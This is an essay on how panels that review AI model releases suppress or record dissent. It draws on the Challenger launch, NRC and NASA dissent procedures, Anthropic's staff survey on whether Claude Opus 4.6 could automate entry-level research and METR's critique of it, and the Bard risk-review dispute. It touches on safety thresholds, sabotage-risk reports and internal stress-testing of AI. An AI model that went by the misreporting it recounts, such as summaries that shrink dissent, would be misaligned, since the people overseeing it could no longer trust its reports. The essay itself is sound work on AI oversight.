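Two approvals outweigh the third reviewer's own evidence, so the third reviewer approves with or without the warning sign. Later reviewers learn nothing from that approval, so the fourth and fifth are in the same position as the third and approve too. Economists call this an information cascade. It reduces the share of defects that a panel of five catches from 83% to 51%, the same as a panel of two. If the last three reviewers all saw the warning sign, their combined evidence would put the chance of a defect at 86%, but none of them would object.

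The cascade depends on reviewers announcing their verdicts without their evidence. If the third reviewer said "I approve, but I saw this warning sign", the fourth could consider that sign along with their own evidence.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 by having students guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the theory predicted them. But people follow others less than the theory implies. Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 experiments and found that when people would have done better to follow others than their own information, they followed others less than half the time. This costs participants money in an experiment, but it helps a review panel, because people who act on their own information reveal it to the rest.

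### Rank, deadlines and money

Airline crews, unlike most laboratory groups, have a boss. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents in which crew errors had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, so a junior pilot was usually the one who needed to speak up. Captains and first officers normally share the flying fairly evenly, so this figure may mean that captains' mistakes are less likely to be challenged, but the review had no comparison group of flights that landed safely.

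Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 office workers, and 85% of them recalled feeling unable at least once to raise an important concern with a boss.

The evidence on money is better, and comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of pay alone is uncertain. Still, reviewers at an AI company are usually its employees, and some own shares in it, so they are closer to the auditors paid by the factories.

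### The night before the Challenger launch

Several of these problems occurred together on January 27, 1986, when NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. If the seals closed too slowly, hot gas could escape. On the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at about 53°F, gas had got past some of the main seals and left jet-black soot.

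That evening the engineers presented their concerns by telephone to managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program, backed him. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted that he couldn't quantify the risk.

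The Marshall managers objected strongly. George Hardy said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, argued that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. By several accounts, he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, and the Thiokol group took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again, but stopped when they realized they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers.

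Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that his side could not do it. Changing the burden of proof can reverse a decision even when the evidence stays the same. If the evidence implied a 20% chance of disaster, a manager who needed strong proof of safety to launch would wait, but one who needed strong proof of danger to wait would launch. Nobody could have fully met the reversed standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

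When the call resumed, Kilminster recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle projects manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Marshall managers didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, had told his boss that he supported them "100 percent" and thought it was too cold to launch, and his boss didn't tell Hardy. So people at both ends of the call had allies they didn't know about. Thiokol's engineers had also just seen their most senior ally change sides. In Asch's experiment, subjects whose ally did this lost the benefit of having one.

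The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the argument. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views to accommodate a major customer.

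### Disagreements about what went wrong

Marshall's managers never accepted this account. Their side is in *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, a history of the center. They saw their questions as ordinary scrutiny and denied asking anyone to prove that the seals would fail. Mulloy pointed out that Thiokol had requested the break itself. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Even some people at Marshall thought the roles had switched that night. But Thiokol also had reasons to please NASA that the commission overlooked, according to the chapter. Its contract was up for renewal, and NASA was looking for a second supplier.

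Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken rules under pressure. She concluded in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that they had followed the rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had together come to treat damage to the seals as normal, because each time an analysis seemed to justify flying again, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. Pressure still mattered in her account because it affected what everyone, including the engineers, considered reasonable. The engineers were so keen to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would start, that they divided up the charts and sent them without checking them together, and NASA then found contradictions in them.

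Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the charts for a different reason. He argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that one simple graph of temperature against damage would have stopped the launch. Damage was certainly more common on cold flights. All four flights below 63°F had damage to seals in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

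Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, replied that the engineers could not have drawn this graph because they had asked for the temperature data and never received it. They added that Tufte had confused air temperature with seal temperature in his version. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but if he was right, a better presentation would not have been enough, and someone needed to get the missing data before the meeting.

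Mulloy told a Senate committee that NASA had fallen into "group-think", and *The Challenger Accident* calls the teleconference a classic case of it. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word in the 1970s to describe close-knit groups that care more about agreement than examining alternatives. The evidence for his theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis relied heavily on famous failures, where symptoms are easy to find in hindsight. In a 1998 review, Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis found that case studies and experiments had rarely produced the full set of symptoms. Experiments have also given inconsistent results on group cohesion, which Janis considered the main cause.

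The Challenger teleconference is an odd example of groupthink. The participants worked for two organizations in three places, and they argued for more than two hours. A reversed burden of proof, pressure from a customer and objections that never reached the right people explain more of what happened than a desire for harmony does.

### Before the reviewers meet

A company can start to counter these problems by writing down, before anyone sees the test results, which results would stop the release. This is the only standard remedy that AI companies clearly describe as a routine part of release decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do a version of it with their capability thresholds.

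Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to decide afterward that a bad result doesn't matter. In experiments by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), people choosing a police chief tended to redefine the job's requirements to suit the male candidate. The bias disappeared when they committed to the requirements before seeing the candidates. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After that, when researchers had to register the outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

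Criteria fail when someone can waive them. After finding serious seal damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Criteria can also leave much room for interpretation, as Anthropic's two November 2026 statements about its AI research threshold illustrate. A gap in the criteria may even be used against an objector, since Mulloy cited the lack of a temperature rule as a reason to launch. Written criteria should therefore let reviewers object to something that no criterion covers.

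Each reviewer can send a secretary a private written judgment before hearing anyone else's view. It should include a verdict, an estimate of the chance of a serious defect, and the main reasons. In Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's 1955 version of Asch's conformity experiment, students who wrote down their answers before hearing the others conformed much less, even when they knew nobody would see what they had written. Writing first also prevents cascades, because nobody has an earlier speaker to follow.

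Collecting judgments privately can lead to worse decisions if the meeting opens by counting them. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group has to discuss its information intensively and without bias. In experiments they published in 2010, people who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to later information and made worse decisions. So the secretary should circulate the facts and reasons before revealing the verdicts. Anthropic collects written comments from staff before it approves a risk assessment, but it hasn't said whether staff write their comments before seeing each other's.

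### During the meeting

Many committees let their most junior members speak first, so that they can't repeat the boss's view. The Sanhedrin did this in capital cases. The practice fits the experiments on conformity and cascades, but there is little direct evidence that it improves real decisions. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a 2001 theoretical paper that this order is not always best when speakers care about looking well informed, because inexperienced members may copy each other.

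Having juniors speak first also does nothing if they already know what the boss wants, or if the boss can overrule them. Thiokol's engineers spoke before Marshall's managers gave their opinions, and Boisjoly objected clearly, but they were overruled. No AI company has said that it uses this order in release meetings.

In a premortem, the chair asks everyone to imagine that the company released the model six months ago and it went badly wrong. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they run out, and the group decides which problems need work before launch. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method to make criticism part of the task, so that a reviewer who raises a problem is cooperating with the group instead of obstructing it.

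Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) examined how many reasons people gave for an outcome and what kind, but did not test whether the reasons were right. Supporters' frequent claim that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying its causes goes back to this study. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) ran a more direct test, in which 178 students assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or simply criticizing it did.

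Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but a premortem might lower confidence in sound releases as much as in unsound ones, so it may not improve judgment. It can also produce a long list of imaginary failures that nobody follows up. No AI company appears to have said publicly that it runs premortems before releases. OpenAI's Safeguards Report includes a list of possible harms, which partly overlaps with what a premortem would produce.

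Another option is to appoint someone to argue against the release. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that an appointed devil's advocate works less well than real disagreement. In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read scripted arguments that seemed to come from three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, the third argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

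Although the arguments were identical, a sincere dissenter led participants to think more broadly about the case, while a devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for their original view. In a second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and rated the solutions people came up with. People who heard the sincere dissenter did better than those who heard any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one whose real opinion matched the role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

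Other studies are more favorable to assigned critics. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed a problem freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared devil's advocates with debates between two opposing plans. In their 25 groups, devil's advocates led to better assumptions but slower planning.

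These findings are compatible, because Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere ones, while *Uncovering hidden profiles* compared assigned critics with no critic. A company should therefore look first for someone who really doubts that the model is ready, and give that person time to prepare and a place in the meeting. If nobody has doubts, an assigned critic is probably better than none. The role works best when the critic investigates, for example by rerunning a test, because a new result is just as informative whether or not the critic believes the objection.

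Anthropic comes closest to doing this. Its alignment stress-testing team's job includes finding weaknesses in the company's own safety arguments, and in 2025 Anthropic published the team's critique of a pilot report on sabotage risks. However, the model it covered was already on the market, so this was not a pre-release review.

Before the final decision, the chair can hold an anonymous poll. Each reviewer gives a verdict and an estimated chance of a serious defect, everyone sees the spread of answers, and the group discusses the differences and votes again. No one answered Reinartz's question to the whole teleconference, although at least four people on the call had argued that evening against launching. A secret ballot might have shown the Marshall managers this opposition. Hardy and William Lucas, the center's director, both later said they would have opposed the launch if they had known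 how strongly the engineers felt.

Deutsch and Gerard found that people conformed less when they answered anonymously than when they answered face to face, though some still conformed. The Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, beat ordinary group meetings in five of eight comparisons and lost in one (Rowe and Wright, 1999). Delphi also gives experts feedback and lets them revise their estimates, so these comparisons don't show how much anonymity contributes.

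Anonymity is hard to preserve on a small panel, where colleagues can often guess who cast the one vote against. The objector also can't answer questions without giving themselves away. Asking reviewers to submit written reasons with their votes helps explain the objection but makes the objector easier to identify. There is no public record of an AI company using anonymous votes to decide on a release.

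### After a unanimous yes

Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for decades, reportedly once postponed a decision because everyone at the meeting agreed with it and he wanted to give them time to develop some disagreement. Janis later recommended that groups hold a "second-chance" meeting after reaching a decision, so that members can express any remaining doubts before it becomes final. The Sanhedrin also waited until the next day to convict anyone in a capital case.

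Nobody seems to have tested such meetings properly on decisions like a product release. The closest experiment is by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), who asked people general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what a second person's guess would have provided when people guessed again immediately, and about a third when they waited three weeks. Giving a reviewer time to reconsider therefore helps, but less than adding another reviewer.

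The rule would also require a second meeting very often, because even reviewers who do the job properly would approve most releases unanimously. A company could limit the rule to releases that might cause severe harm, wait at least a night, and bring in one person who has read the evidence file but did not attend the first meeting. Without that person, the panel may just repeat what it said the day before. No AI company has announced such a rule, and many would probably resist one, because a delay looks most pointless when the panel is unanimous.

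## How dissent is recorded and reported

Even a clear objection can have no effect if it never reaches the approver. The officials who launched Challenger did not know that engineers had argued against the launch the night before. A written objection is harder to lose, and people can check later whether it was right. But none of the seven AI developers has published a rule that every reviewer's objection must go into the decision record and receive an answer.

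### What a useful record contains

A good record lets someone who took no part in the decision work out why a release went ahead and how close it was. In the table's invented example, the developer has decided in advance not to release the model if it succeeds on more than 50% of 200 hacking tasks.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Who took part | Five reviewers and the approver, by name |
| What they read | Three reviewers read the whole evidence file; two read the summary and the chapter on hacking |
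| Votes | 4 for, 1 against, 0 abstaining |
| Reasons for the objection | The test software crashed on 60 tasks, and the team counted every crash as a failure, so the reported score of 35% may be too low |
| Answer | The team reran the 60 tasks and the model succeeded on 24, which raises the score to 47% |
| What would reopen the decision | A score above 50% on any later run |

The corrected score no longer looks comfortably below the limit. A model that succeeds half the time in the long run would score 47% or less on 200 tasks about one time in five, so the approver has a good reason to ask for more testing. A record containing only the words "approved, 4 to 1" would omit both the correction and the reason for more testing.

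The record should include abstentions and what reviewers read, so that a reviewer who had no time to read the file is not counted as a supporter. The final entry gives the objector something to watch for after launch and makes it easier to reopen the decision without anyone having to admit it was wrong.

### Minutes of research ethics boards

The simplest working system for recording dissent is the one used by American ethics boards that review research on human subjects. Under section 46.115 of the federal regulations, a board's minutes must show who attended, what the board decided, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. They must also give the reasons for requiring changes to a study or rejecting it, and summarize any disputed issues and how the board resolved them. The board also keeps the research proposals. It must keep records about a study for at least three years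 after the study ends, and federal officials can inspect them.

The main advantage of minutes is that members can record dissent without filing anything. The board records votes at every meeting, so members can vote no as an ordinary part of the job, without being seen as complainants.

The rule requires vote totals but not names, and it does not require any sign that members read the proposal. A board that approves a study without changes doesn't have to explain why unless members disputed something. Even then, whoever writes the minutes can reduce a twenty-minute argument to one bland sentence. An AI company could fill most of these gaps by recording names with votes and letting each objector write their own paragraph.

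### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, has a more elaborate system. Its staff use one procedure to object to a draft document and another to challenge a position the agency has adopted.

NRC (2020) describes the non-concurrence process, the agency's procedure for dissent on drafts. An employee first tries to settle the disagreement informally. If that fails, the employee fills in Section A of a form with the reasons for objecting, the possible effect on the agency's mission and any proposed alternatives. The employee's supervisor signs to confirm having read it and can comment in Section B.

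A senior executive, normally one level above the person who will sign the document, then takes charge of the response. If the objector wants a written answer, a coordinator summarizes the issues and the objector corrects the summary until they agree on it. The coordinator then explains in Section C what the agency did about the objection and why. The explanation must be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow.

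The whole form then goes to everyone who must sign off on the document, including those who have already signed, who can then withdraw their agreement. This is probably the most useful step for a release gate to copy. With a form like this, opponents of the Challenger launch at Thiokol and at Marshall would have seen that they had allies.

The agency normally has to finish the process before it issues the document, but the objector has no veto. The document need not mention the objection, but if it goes to the agency's commissioners, the form goes with it. If the objector is eventually satisfied and signs off, the official document does not mention the dispute, though the agency keeps the form. Objectors can ask the agency to publish the form, and managers decide whether to do so.

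Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion under the procedure in NRC (2023). The objector describes the position, what they think is wrong with it, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and the alternatives. A panel, normally of three people, then investigates. The objector can nominate candidates, and the panel should normally include one of them. Panel members should not have authority over the objector and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position.

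The panel reports to a senior manager, who can reject its conclusions but must explain the decision in writing. Employees can then appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency won't consider the same issue again unless someone brings significant new information.

The NRC's procedures were slow. The agency aimed to settle a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, about six months, and an appeal within another 77. Non-concurrences took 59 business days. In March 2026 the agency revised both procedures, mainly to speed them up, so some details of the older directives may have changed. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives the new targets as 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions.

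The NRC now ranks objections by their importance to safety, checks whether it has dealt with the same issues before, and frees the staff assigned to them from other work. In two trials, handling non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough. Two cases can't show whether he is right, since hasty dismissals would also have met the target.

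The old timetable would be too slow for most AI releases, because a company might launch several more models before it answered an objection to the first. The new one could conceivably work for a major release. A company could also copy the division between the two procedures. An objection to a model awaiting release needs an answer before launch, but an objection to where the company sets its danger threshold can wait a few weeks for a proper investigation.

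### NASA's formal dissent

NASA relies more on appeals to higher management. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident investigators recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA now has "technical authorities", senior specialists in engineering, safety and health whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the projects they oversee. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), they help dissenters through the process and make sure there is a record of the result.

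Under NASA (2023), a team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. Dissenters must specifically ask for the dissent to go on record. Both sides then write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations, which helps a manager see where they disagree. They present these together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal level by level, as far as NASA's Administrator. Any manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

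NASA's presentation *Dissenting Opinion Process* describes an earlier version of the process, in which the memorandum about a dissent went to the next level of management and the level above that received notice of it. Informing two levels makes it less likely that an objection stops with one manager, as Ben Powers's did at Marshall.

NASA requires a dissent to have a "clear and sound rationale". This rules out dissent from mere stubbornness, but it may also rule out dissent from people who, like Roger Boisjoly, have a good reason to worry but little data. An AI company could let reviewers dissent by raising a question that remains open after testing.

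| | Ethics board minutes | NRC non-concurrence | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Members present | Objector, supervisor and everyone signing off | Dissenter, opposing side and deciding manager |
| What they read | Proposal kept on file, but not who read it | Everyone signing off receives the form | Facts that both sides accept |
| Votes | For, against and abstaining | Each person signs off or objects | None |
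| Reasons | For changes or rejection, and on disputed issues | Objector's reasons and alternatives | Both sides' reasons |
| Answer to the objection | Summary of how the board resolved it | Written evaluation if the objector wants one | Explanation from any manager who rejects it |
| How to reopen the decision | No rule | File a differing professional opinion afterward | Appeal to the next level |

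### Whether staff use these procedures

The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and its staff use the two formal procedures about ten times a year or less. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the agency, concluded that filings can increase or decrease for good or bad reasons, so the total does not measure how well the procedures work. Few filings could mean that colleagues settle most disputes by talking, or that they are afraid to file.

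A 2015 staff survey suggests that fear deters some employees from using the procedures. The survey is part of the agency's own study of reprisals, which it released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). About 62% of employees said they would be willing to use the procedures and about 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% (about 12% of all employees) gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of employees thought that filing hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know.

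Some employees who feared that dissent would hurt their careers may have been right. The NRC's inspector general confirmed in 2010 that several people had received lower performance ratings right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that filing was the cause. The same office had reported similar fears ten years earlier in *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, along with cases that took years.

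The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although it had not changed significantly since 2009. Lochbaum (2018), a critic of the agency, pointed out in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that the NRC had intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers were afraid to raise concerns than at the NRC itself.

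Hyde and colleagues, who worked at NASA's Goddard center, described how disputes can keep distracting a project after it has accepted a risk. They said this happens most often when people still strongly disagree but nobody has filed a formal dissent to force a resolution. In February 2026, NASA released its investigation of the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner, which had technical trouble while docking with the space station. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, wrote that the flight seemed to have suffered from many of the problems he had found when he studied the Columbia accident, including a culture in which experts struggled to express dissent. If he is right, two decades of reform and a right of appeal to the Administrator were not enough to fix that culture.

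There is less evidence that recorded dissent improves decisions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) called non-concurrence a valuable tool for discussion that generally worked as intended, but found that the agency could better collect lessons from past cases. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the objections turned out to be right. Managers whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing.

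An NRC staff paper proposing changes to reactor inspections disclosed a non-concurrence over the criteria for deciding which inspection findings are more than minor. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners approved what appears to be the same plan in March 2026. The objection seems to have failed, but the commissioners knew about it when they decided.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

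In the best-documented case at an AI company, Anthropic surveyed 16 people to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. A model that could do this might greatly speed up the development of more dangerous models, so the answer affects which safeguards Anthropic needs.

Benchmark tests could no longer settle whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users, and none of them thought it could replace one. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the survey became the main evidence.

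METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the 16 employees answered the key question, which was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and the other five answered differently.

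Anthropic contacted those five individually. The company said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four ended up in the lowest category. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The company then wrote in its February Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

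Anthropic disclosed the five initial answers in the system card for Opus 4.6. But successive summaries reported less of the disagreement, going from five people out of 16 to one who had not answered, and then to none. An approver who read only the Risk Report's sentence would have had no reason to ask about the five.

METR proposed the more accurate statement that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It would be even better to include the first-round answers, so that readers know four people changed theirs after a message from the company.

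### METR's criticisms of the survey

METR thought the survey was weak evidence even with the count corrected. It rated the wide range covered by the lowest answer as a significant problem. Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as fifteen who saw a 1% chance, but a company would want to treat those results very differently. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

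The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned the safety level that Anthropic was considering, and its opening described the survey to employees as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the title and opening a minor issue, and thought the label might lead people to understate what the model could do.

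Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure, because the follow-up can lower the number of worrying answers but can't raise it. Suppose four of 16 employees think a model meets a threshold and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Three of the four believers and three of the 12 doubters then answer yes. If the company talks only to those six and corrects the misreadings, three yes answers are left. If it talks to all 16, it also finds the fourth believer, who had answered no.

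METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. It classed the selective follow-up and the small sample as minor issues, but the small sample still limits what anyone can conclude. If the 16 employees were a random sample of a large group and five gave a worrying answer, the true share in the group could plausibly be from 14% to 56%. Even if 15 out of 15 had agreed from the start, up to about 18% of the group might disagree.

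A larger sample would not help if employees are bad at judging AI's effect on their own work. METR doubted their judgment because, in its own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. Overestimating AI in this way would make a survey's results look too alarming, but METR's broader point was that such answers are unreliable in general.

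It also questioned the threshold. An AI could speed up AI progress enormously without replacing every researcher, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analyzing the results while people chose the research direction. All 16 employees could therefore correctly answer no even if the danger was present.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field.

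That last piece of evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR could use it in April but an approver in February could not. The decision seems to have turned out well, but the record available at the time did not justify as much confidence as the company expressed. A company that judged its gate only by results would miss this problem.

### How the correction worked

METR began its official review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and finished on April 27. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response. METR expected Anthropic to state that one employee had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since leaving it out slightly overstated the result.

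METR then published both its original review and an updated one that assumed these changes, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both is good practice for a dissent record because the objection remains visible after the company has dealt with it. If METR had published only the updated version, readers might have concluded that it had never objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence.

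Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants Anthropic's control to be limited to redactions in future.

Anthropic publishes less about what its internal critics say. Before Opus 4.5 launched, the company's stress-testing team critiqued the report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and the critique went to the two approvers. Anthropic's public account of the release decision mentions the critique but doesn't summarize it, so outsiders can't tell whether the team disagreed with the report.

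### The assessment of Google's Bard

A manager can also change an objection before it reaches the approver. In April 2023, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the *New York Times* that two reviewers in the Google group that assessed the risks of new AI products had recommended blocking the imminent release of Bard, the company's first public rival to ChatGPT. According to two people familiar with the process, the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the reviewers' assessment and played down the risks. Google released Bard in March 2023.

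Gennai gave a different account. She told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added more risks and harms to the document. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Gennai also told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who made the decision.

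The public can't tell who is right without seeing both versions. But the dispute probably wouldn't have arisen if Google had kept the reviewers' original text and put Gennai's corrections next to it. The NRC's form works this way, with the objector writing Section A and the supervisor commenting in Section B. A supervisor who thinks the objection is badly mistaken can explain why without editing it.

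A company could apply the same rule with ordinary software that saves each version and the name of whoever changed it. Reviewers should also be free to recommend against a release, even if their official task is only to list risks. An approver who receives a list of twenty risks can't tell whether the people who compiled it thought the risks were acceptable.

### Lawsuits, leaks and guarded reviewers

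The main argument against recording dissent in writing is that reviewers will be less honest. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other. If a reviewer warns in writing that a model could help someone commit a particular kind of crime, and it later does, the warning is strong evidence that the company knew of the risk. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer conversations, and reviewers may tone down their words if they expect a court or a journalist to read them.

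Some companies have avoided keeping written records or restricted access to internal discussions. In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search and criticized how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. In 2021, Facebook barred most staff from some internal discussion groups about safety after former employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's internal research.

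The best evidence on candor comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee, the FOMC, had long taped its meetings, but most members didn't know that the staff kept transcripts. They found out in 1993, and the Fed decided to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) also found more conformity, but it found that less experienced members came better prepared, and concluded that this benefit probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

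The objection has some force, particularly against word-for-word transcripts, which expose half-formed thoughts. It is weaker against a short written dissent, because the dissenter chooses what to include. The Fed itself publishes the names of members who vote against a decision, with a brief reason, within weeks.

Keeping no record is legally risky too. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. One reason was that the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. A company accused under California's SB 53 of skipping its own published review would need records to show that the review took place. If it rejected an objection for a good reason, a record made at the time would be better evidence of that reason than an executive's later recollection.

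Companies can reduce the remaining risk in several ways, but none removes it. The NRC restricts access to a differing professional opinion while the case is open, although it lists the subject on an internal website. Restricting access makes leaks less likely, but a court can still order a company to hand over the documents. Copying a lawyer on an engineer's objection doesn't generally make it privileged, because the privilege covers requests for legal advice. Tight restrictions also keep other reviewers from seeing an objection and responding to it.

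Delaying publication protects trade secrets and gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. The Fed's experience suggests that delay does less to protect candor, since members became more guarded even with a five-year delay. For security flaws, a company can instead redact the details and have an outsider check whether the omissions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, begins with a statement that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.

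Reviewers could also give their reasons anonymously. At the NRC, someone who wants confidentiality can have a manager file a differing professional opinion and relay questions and answers, so that the objector can reply without being named. Colleagues on a small panel may still guess who it is.

A company reveals the least if it publishes only the number of objections. Even without the reasons, a total of zero over 20 releases could be a warning sign, because five independent reviewers would rarely agree that often. The company should also publish how many objections led to a change or a delay. Otherwise, a panel that the approver always ignores would look healthy.

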